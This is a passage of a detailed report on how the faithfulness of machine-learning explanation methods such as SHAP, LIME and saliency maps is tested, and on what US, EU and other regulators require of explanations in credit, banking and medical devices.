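| Missed payments | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High debt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is deleted, favours debt over missed payments. Deleting the missed payments changes little because a low credit score gives the model much the same information, whereas high debt makes the applicant's other problems worse. Sufficiency, which measures how well a feature preserves the prediction by itself, favours missed payments because high debt means little alone. The two measures disagree even though the model's workings are fully known.

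Unlike those two scores, a measure called infidelity uses the size of the attributions. For each of a set of changes to the input, it adds up the attributions of whatever changed to predict the effect on the output. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so which method scores better can depend on the changes chosen. In the two-input loan model, where the applicant's risk was 0.60, SHAP gave missed payments 0.30 and debt 0.20, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gave 0.40 and 0.30. If the tester removes one problem at a time, LIME's attributions match both effects exactly and SHAP's are off by 0.10 each time, so infidelity is 0 for LIME and 0.01 for SHAP. If the tester also removes both problems together and counts all three changes equally, infidelity is about 0.013 for LIME and 0.007 for SHAP.

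In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of reasons may mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and a tester has to decide which meaning applies before measuring accuracy.

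### Unnatural inputs and retraining

As with SHAP, the tester must replace a removed input with something, such as grey pixels or an average income. The altered case may resemble nothing in the training data, so its score may fall because the case is unusual rather than because the removed input mattered to the prediction.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a deep network that classified 76.68% of a large set of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

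ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests how well an explanation method ranks pixels by importance. It removes the pixels that the explanation ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative values as the gradient passes back through the network) did no better than random. The only methods that did clearly better were two that combine explanations of many noisy copies of each image.

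Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR with a linear model on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed inputs in that order, which made the ranking look informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

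However, ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one that needed explaining. If the bank that rejected people for their postcode retrained its model without postcodes, the new model might be just as accurate by using the branch where each person applied. ROAR would then give a low score to the explanation that correctly named the postcode. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs and recommend removing features in stages, so that accuracy drops sharply once the last input carrying the information is removed.

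The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the correct answer to the network. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and the tester removes it. A network retrained on the altered images can learn to use the position of the hole instead, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores badly. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the gaps so that they are hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

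Another fault of ROAR and ROAD is that an explanation method can score well by marking pixels in solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps before testing them. The blurring did not use the model, so it could not add information about it, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. They also found that networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were still right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle.

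More recent studies remove parts of the input differently. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes patches in patterns that do not depend on the image or its class, so the gaps do not reveal the class. It also trains the model on images with the same kind of gaps, so they are familiar at test time. In *DocXEval*, a study of deep networks that read receipts, forms and letters, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried several fillers on randomly chosen parts of each document and kept the ones that reduced performance least. They reasoned that every filler removes the information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the filler being unfamiliar to the network. However, a filler that leaves some information behind would also reduce performance less, so this check works only if the removal is complete.

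### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for heat maps that explain deep image classifiers. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heat map with the original. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized the shuffled labels. This network did no better than chance on new images.

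Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were lost. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither a model nor training data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had lost their weights, so an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for genuine explanations, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original.

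Passing the scrambling test, which randomizes a model's weights, shows only that the explanation depends on those weights. A program that used the weights to seed a pattern of random dots would pass perfectly and explain nothing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weakness affects real comparisons. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise, so noisy methods score well. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the scrambling test, but clearly better on a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy.

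Failing this test does not prove that an explanation is inaccurate either. Binder and colleagues point out that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Some networks also contain connections that carry signals past the scrambled layer. In one such network, the outputs after scrambling still correlated strongly with the originals, so an accurate explanation should have stayed similar too.

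The result of comparing maps from a trained and an untrained network also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit on a blank background is the only thing in the picture. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use, so an accurate method can produce similar maps for both. When they designed tasks on which the two networks should respond to different things, guided backpropagation passed the test.

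Researchers have since tried to repair the scrambling test. *REPEAT* (2024) describes a version that checks whether maps become more disordered when the network is random. This assumes that accurate maps are tidy, but an accurate map of a network that relies on many faint cues may be untidy. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the scrambling test under fidelity (faithfulness). Given the criticisms, the test is better for screening out methods that ignore the model than for ranking the rest.

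### Cases with a known answer

Ground-truth tests supply the missing answer by using a model or dataset designed so that the correct explanation is known in advance. Sometimes the researcher writes the model by hand, as with the small network used above to illustrate LRP, in which the second input should receive no credit. More often the researcher constructs the data and trains an ordinary network on them.

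Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled each pair by whichever object belonged to a fixed group of classes. In this example the label depended only on the espresso. Heat maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso side, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct map for the same image depended on the network. The methods they tried highlighted the right object in each case.

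Building the data does not guarantee that the network uses the intended feature. The digit and shape networks were right 99% of the time, which would be very unlikely if they used the wrong object. The network for photograph pairs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may have relied on something else in some images. Planting a shortcut lets researchers check more directly whether a network uses a feature. Suppose a researcher adds a small mark to every training X-ray that shows pneumonia. Before testing any explanation, she should add the mark to healthy X-rays and check whether the network's pneumonia score rises. If it does, a heat map that leaves out the mark has missed something the network uses; otherwise, the heat map may be right.

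Passing such a test shows that a method can find one kind of cause in one kind of model. A bright mark in a corner is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a difference in contrast between two scanners.

Known answers are also clearest when an input has no influence at all. Even with the loan formula in full view, the effect of clearing the missed payments differs from their SHAP value. A benchmark that counts one of these as the truth has already chosen the question. (Regions drawn by experts are a different yardstick, because they show where a doctor sees disease and not what the network used.)

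### Stability

A stability test checks whether an explanation stays about the same under changes that should not affect it. The tester can rerun a method that samples at random, retrain the model from a different starting point or alter the input slightly. A common measure for altered inputs is the largest change in the explanation across a set of small changes to the input. *XAI-Units* (2025) lists this measure as max-sensitivity.

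Instability is a warning that an explanation may be inaccurate, particularly when rerunning the method on the same model and case gives a different answer. An applicant would then get different reasons for the same decision. Stability is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a method that gave missed payments as the reason for every rejection would be perfectly stable and often wrong. An edge detector's output also stays the same when the network changes, so it explains nothing about the network. In the study by Saifullah and colleagues, an attention-based method ranked first for stability but was not among the best four for faithfulness.

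Sometimes an accurate explanation has to be unstable. If a small change in income moves an applicant into a region where the model uses other inputs, the explanation should change too. An explanation that changes after retraining may likewise be accurate, because the model may have changed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three deep networks on chest X-rays and compared their heat maps before and after the final stage of training, using only images that all three classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the areas highlighted before and after overlapped most for InceptionV3 (0.777, where 1 is identical), followed by DenseNet201 (0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201 had the highest overlap (0.690), followed by InceptionV3 (0.643). The third network, ResNet50V2,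 had the lowest overlap with both methods.

Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method, and the swap at the top of the ranking supports this. But low overlap is not evidence of inaccuracy, because the final stage of training changed the networks' weights and improved their performance, so the networks may have begun to use different parts of the image.

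Retraining can also change the results of other tests. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a deep network on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The network classified as well as before, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five repetitions. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The sufficiency score alone cannot show whether SHAP had become less accurate or the network had started relying on more words.

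### Agreement between methods

When no test is conclusive, analysts may run several methods and trust the findings they share, but the methods often agree on little. Elangovan and Ting cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, with no standard way to resolve them. This "disagreement problem" was already a familiar complaint about LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients before 2025.

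Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. They can also agree and both be wrong, because many methods work in similar ways. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on artificial cases, so the same flaw can distort both. In networks where LRP's basic rule equals input times slope, agreement between the two adds no evidence. Two methods that use the same badly chosen baseline can share the resulting error. Agreement is more informative between methods that work differently, such as LRP and a test that covers parts of the image. Developers can also build a model whose explanations mislead an auditor.

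Two models can share a most important feature but respond differently when it changes. For example, the length of the loan might matter most in two lenders' models, but a longer loan might raise the predicted risk in one and lower it in the other. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares models that predict about equally well. For pairs that share a most important feature, it measures how often changing that feature moves both predictions in the same direction.

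### Do the tests agree with one another?

Tomsett and colleagues reported in 2020 that several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with one another, and that a method that scored highest on one often scored lowest on another. Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that studies should use several measures and report where the measures conflict.

Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods to four deep networks on eight sets of documents and scored them with 17 measures, ten of which assess faithfulness or something closely related. Several deletion-type scores, including sufficiency, ranked the methods in much the same order. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because the slightest irregularity in a curve results in a 0. Infidelity was almost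 the same for most methods.

The agreement among the deletion-type scores is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be, because they are all computed by removing parts of the input and measuring the effect. In this study they also used the same fillers and the same division of each document into parts. Occlusion, the method that ranked highest for faithfulness, also works by covering parts of the input and recording the change. Its rank is high partly because it closely matches the tests, but this is not a problem if the user wants to know what happens when part of a document is missing.

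Shanklin and colleagues would not expect the scores to converge even with perfect measurement, because each measure formalizes a different claim. They therefore want testers to justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. A high sufficiency score would not tell an applicant what to change, or a validator whether a model ignores an input. For the applicant, a sensible test alters the named reason within a realistic range and checks whether the decision changes. The validator needs to vary the input across many cases and check whether the output stays the same.

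### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some attribution methods, no test that uses only the attributions can do better than guessing, in the worst case, at how a model's output responds to changes near a given case. The result applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that satisfies two of the Shapley axioms, efficiency and additivity. It also requires a class of models flexible enough that the output can change near the case without changing elsewhere, a condition that deep networks easily meet.

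An input can have the same attribution in two models even though a small change in that input would have opposite effects on their predictions. For example, a model might predict risk from one input, debt as a share of yearly income. The risk is 0.10 at the baseline of no debt and 0.60 for an applicant whose debt equals her income. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference between these two risks must attribute 0.50 to debt, because debt is the only input. This holds whether the risk rises steadily with debt, so that repaying a little would lower it, or climbs to 0.80 just below her level of debt and then falls to 0.60, so that repaying a little would raise it.

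The same trick works for a model with many inputs if we add a term that depends only on debt. This term equals zero at both the baseline and the applicant's own debt, and slopes steeply in between. SHAP and integrated gradients attribute nothing to it, so the applicant's attributions stay the same, but the effect of a small repayment can reverse.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP is usually wrong about trained models, and a method may still be reliable on a particular model and task. The theorem also does not apply to simpler classes of model. In a linear model with a known baseline, dividing a feature's attribution by the input's distance from the baseline gives the feature's coefficient, which determines the effect of any change to that feature. The proof does not cover methods that do not satisfy both axioms, such as LIME, but this does not guarantee that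 they are reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether repaying a tenth of her debt would get her the loan, the bank can change that one figure and read the new output. This answers her question about the model without any attribution. The number of runs needed grows quickly when the question covers many inputs at once or every possible change, and the answer holds only for the cases the bank runs.

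## What do regulators require of an explanation?

US credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual reasons for the decision, so a merely plausible reason is not enough. Most other rules are weaker or require something different. Bank supervisors want banks to understand and control their models. European law gives some people a right to an explanation they can understand. Medical device rules require manufacturers to supply information about a device, but generally not a reason for each output.

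| Rule | Who must explain what to whom | Must the explanation be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law (ECOA and Regulation B) | The lender gives a rejected applicant the principal reasons | Yes, but the rule prescribes no test for complex models |
| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Nobody has to explain an output; a bank may use interpretability measures to validate a model | The guidance sets no standard |
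| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organization responsible for an automated decision explains its logic to the person affected | It must describe the procedure actually applied; the law prescribes no test |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organization using a listed high-risk system explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | It must be "clear and meaningful"; the Act prescribes no test |
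| US and EU medical device rules | The manufacturer informs users about the device | The manufacturer must support its claims about the device, but has no general duty to explain each output |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to notify applicants when they refuse credit. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, the notice must either give the reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them within 60 days. If an applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. Under section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

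The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a standard quoted in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). This is a requirement of faithfulness. The official commentary on the regulation, as quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, adds that lenders must disclose the actual reasons even if applicants cannot see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The bank that rejected an applicant because of her postcode would therefore have to name the postcode. Giving missed payments as the reason would break the rule, however convincing the loan officer found it. (Naming the postcode would not make the refusal lawful, because ECOA separately prohibits discrimination.)

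Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons for an adverse decision. Its official commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which assume a score that awards points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among either applicants who just passed or all applicants, then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

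The two comparisons can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for debt. The averages for applicants who just passed are 30 and 50, so her largest shortfall is in debt. The averages for all applicants are 45 and 50, so her largest shortfall is in payment history. Both reasons describe the scorecard correctly, just as SHAP values from two baselines can both be correct. The lender does not have to tell her how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may not help her much in deciding what to change.

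A deep network does not assign points to individual factors, so a lender has to calculate something equivalent, usually with an attribution method. Finance researchers have begun to test whether these methods identify the right reasons.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. The bureau withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking a reason on the checklist in one of the bureau's sample forms is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal. The National Consumer Law Center's library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the 2023 one.

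The bureau withdrew its advice, but the law did not change. Lenders with complex models still have to give accurate reasons, with less official guidance on how to do so. ECOA applies only to creditors, but landlords, employers and insurers who act on a consumer report have separate notice duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### What US bank supervisors look for

Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong or that staff misuse them. From 2011, the main US guidance on this was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers credit models built as deep networks or tree ensembles,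 but not generative AI or AI that can carry out tasks on its own (agentic AI).

The agencies mention explanation methods only once in the guidance, suggesting that "interpretability measures", or comparison with other models, may be more practical for some models than assessing their theoretical basis. They require neither, and they set no standard for an explanation's accuracy. They also describe outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares its model's outputs with what later happened. A model that rejects applicants because of their postcode could do well on this check if people in that postcode default more often, even if the bank never mentioned postcodes in its explanations.

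The guidance is not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its own 2021 handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. It also had examiners check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. The new guidance contains neither provision. The OCC also announced in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

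In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) intends it mainly for generative and agentic systems. Examiners are to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple program that can start payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the framework is not legally binding but that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

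Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework lists compliance and transparency among its 16 components, and Regulation B applies regardless of what examiners are told to review. But an applicant cannot easily tell whether the reasons in her denial notice are the real ones, so enforcing the duty to give accurate reasons depends heavily on someone with access to the model checking them.

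*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes this as the start of an effort to define AI oversight inside banks and financial technology companies. Unlike Regulation B, which gives the applicant a right, the playbook helps examiners inspect a bank.

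### Supervisors outside the United States

On October 7, 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. They take effect a year later, and institutions may introduce them in phases, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions must manage AI risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. They also remain responsible for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. According to Fintech News Singapore, the November 2025 draft included explainability among the matters that need controls. The authority plans to consult again in 2027 on guidance for agentic AI, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management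 guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

National rules differ most on models bought from suppliers, who may refuse to reveal how the models work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare the rules in the United Arab Emirates and Japan. A bank in the Emirates must treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Japan's principles allow for validators having to work with the best information available. In a 2024 UK survey, half the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

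Regulators also define explainability differently. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, so it depends on the audience as well as the model. A bank could better satisfy the UK definition by simplifying an explanation, but this could make the explanation less accurate.

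Some rules require banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans to produce "plausible and intuitive" estimates. Dutch supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, point out that an AI model can estimate risk better than a traditional model even when its result is unintuitive. The requirement applies to the model's estimates, but it also gives banks a reason to prefer explanations that match what supervisors expect.

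### Allowing models that banks cannot fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors. They list five limitations of explanation methods:

- **Inaccuracy:** an explanation may misdescribe the model's actual decision.
- **Instability:** a small change in the input can lead to a drastically different explanation.
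- **Poor generalization:** an explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- **No ground truth:** no universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- **Misleading interpretations:** a wrong explanation can look plausible.

The list is sound, although instability is not always a fault. Explanations can be tested against a known correct answer in models built for that purpose, but a supervisor has no agreed correct answer for the bank's own model.

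The paper accepts that some deep networks cannot meet a strict requirement to explain how they reach an outcome. It proposes that supervisors first ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones. If the advantage is clear and large, supervisors could allow the model to fall somewhat short of the explainability standard, depending on how risky its use is. The paper argues that banning such models could deprive banks of better risk management and customers of better service.

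In return, banks would test often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, monitor the model continuously and strengthen human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit such models to certain kinds of loan or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own model.

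These safeguards protect a bank from losing money better than they protect an applicant from being misled. A model that rejects everyone from one district is consistent, and no circuit breaker would stop it. Output floors protect the bank's solvency but do not help the applicants it rejects. A US lender that received such a waiver would still have to give rejected applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

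The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes a similar position in its July 2025 guidance, summarized by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. It suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognizing the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. If they cannot make a system as explainable as desired, they should add other safeguards, such as human oversight.

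The same guidance shows how an insurer might use SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She could easily conclude that a clean driving record would cut her premium by 40%. SHAP values do not show this, so an insurer could follow the advice to use SHAP and still mislead her.

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), an earlier BIS paper, suggested that authorities give guidance on how to choose explanation methods and assess their effectiveness. Such guidance would address the problem more directly than requiring a particular tool, because it would make banks justify the explanation as well as the model.

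### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a company that only calculates scores may fall under these rules.

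The court explained what the information must contain in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

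The phrase "actually applied" suggests that an explanation should be faithful to the procedure used, and the explanation the court proposed resembles a counterfactual. The court did not specify a technical test or say how many alternatives a person should receive when any of several changes would have altered the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people the right to ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers listed uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, when the decision significantly affects the person. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also applies when a human took part in the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

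Under the 2024 text, this right and most duties on the listed uses start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Later amendments may have changed the original dates.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Developers therefore have a motive to supply an explanation, since it can help exempt their product from FDA regulation. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would defeat the purpose of the exemption, because the clinician's review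 would only appear independent. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so most deep networks that read scans are still regulated as devices.

In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations. They recommend communicating its logic only "when available", and so accept that it may be unavailable.

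The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise requires evidence of safety and performance, along with instructions that state a device's limitations. It does not generally require a device to explain each result. The AI Act adds that high-risk systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. These systems include AI devices that need approval from an independent assessment body. The Act set August 2027 as the date when the requirement would start to apply to these devices, and the Commission has proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

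The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover most of these devices, because their uses are not on its list. A hospital patient may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone refused a loan. If a doctor makes the final decision, the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not help the patient either.

### Psychology

The rules that apply to a psychological tool depend largely on the purpose its maker claims for it, so the same model could be a medical device in one product and not in another. In the EU, software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing depression or predicting its course is a medical device. US law also treats diagnostic software as a device unless an exemption applies. An app that encourages relaxation without claiming to treat any condition is generally not a medical device.

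The AI Act also limits emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces or voices. Since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It lists most other uses as high-risk. The definition covers a program that infers sadness from a person's voice, but not one that infers it from the wording of a message, because text is not biometric data.

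The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. A psychologist who trains a network on brain recordings to study memory therefore has no duty under the Act to explain the network or test the explanation. Data protection law still governs the recordings if they can identify people. The exemption ends if someone uses the system for another purpose. For example, an employer who monitored staff with a laboratory model that infers anger from voices would come under the ban, and a faithful explanation of the model would not make that use lawful.

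## What have finance studies used, and do their explanations survive testing?

Finance researchers have mostly explained models that make credit decisions, and few have tested whether the explanations were accurate. Those few tests gave mixed results. On credit models with hundreds of inputs, the inputs SHAP selected as reasons affected the decision more than randomly chosen inputs did, while LIME did little better than chance. Even the best SHAP explanations accounted for only a small part of a typical rejection, and running SHAP twice on the same applicant sometimes produced different reasons.

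### What researchers have explained

Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*, reviewed 138 articles from 2005 to 2022, 80% of them published from 2020 to 2022. Credit management accounted for 44% of the articles, and most of these scored applicants or assessed loan risk. Another 23 articles dealt with risk management, most commonly fraud (39%), with bankruptcy making up 13%. The rest covered tasks such as choosing a portfolio and predicting share prices.

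Deep networks make up a minority of this work. Among opaque models, researchers most often explained neural networks and two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forests. The review's table of methods lists about 26 articles, roughly a fifth of the total, under neural networks alone. A larger group used several kinds of model. That fifth may overstate the share of deep learning, because the label also covers small networks with few layers.

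A typical credit study trains a tree ensemble and explains its predictions with SHAP. De Lange and colleagues, for example, predicted defaults on unsecured consumer loans with LightGBM, a tree ensemble, and used SHAP to show how each input affected the predictions. Bussmann and colleagues explained an XGBoost model of loans between private individuals and grouped the borrowers by the explanations of their predictions. Of the studies in the review, 45% measured feature relevance, 18% approximated the model with a simpler one, and 15% explained single cases by other means, such as LIME or counterfactuals. The review has no separate category for LRP.

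Only 16 of the 138 articles evaluated a new explanation method or framework. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas conclude that most researchers put more effort into evaluating the model than the explanation.

### Networks that look for fraud, accounting errors and forged banknotes

Three of the studies that Černevičienė and Kabašinskas describe explained neural networks used outside lending. Each adapted a standard method to fix a weakness.

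Tian and Liu (2020) explained why a deep network had flagged a card transaction as fraudulent. Their method, MANE, fits a simple model near the transaction, as LIME does, but that model can also use combinations of inputs, which a tree ensemble finds. In the invented loan model, a surrogate that could also use the product of the two inputs would reproduce all four outputs exactly, including the extra risk that LIME's linear surrogate missed.

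Tian and Liu measured how closely their surrogate matched the network near each transaction and used a second score to check the features the surrogate selected. On real financial data, the surrogate did better than existing methods. This is more testing than most finance studies report, but the surrogate could match the network closely and still rely on correlated inputs.

Müller and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder for financial audits. This network learns to compress each accounting record and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unusual records less accurately than ordinary ones, so auditors can use large reconstruction errors to decide which records to examine. Their method, RESHAPE, extends SHAP to divide this error among the record's attributes. An auditor can then see, for instance, that an entry stands out because of its amount rather than its account. They also proposed a framework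 for comparing explanation methods on audit data. A faithful explanation shows what made the record hard to rebuild, but the auditor must still find out whether the entry is an error, a fraud or a legitimate one-off payment.

Han and Kim (2019) explained a network that recognizes banknotes and detects counterfeits. Grad-CAM's heat maps can come out blank when the average slopes are negative, so their variant, pGrad-CAM, uses the slopes pixel by pixel and keeps the positive areas.

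The new maps show more, which helps someone inspecting a suspicious note, but they are not necessarily more accurate. pGrad-CAM keeps only positive slopes, so it leaves out whatever counted against the classification. A deletion test would show whether the network depended on the highlighted areas.

### Testing the reasons for 3,000 rejections

US lenders have to give rejected applicants the actual reasons for the decision. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested whether explanation tools can find those reasons. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, ran the study with Stanford researchers.

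They used credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. Each model predicted whether a person would fall seriously behind on a card, have a card debt written off or go bankrupt within two years of opening the account. The researchers trained four models:

- a logistic regression with 44 inputs
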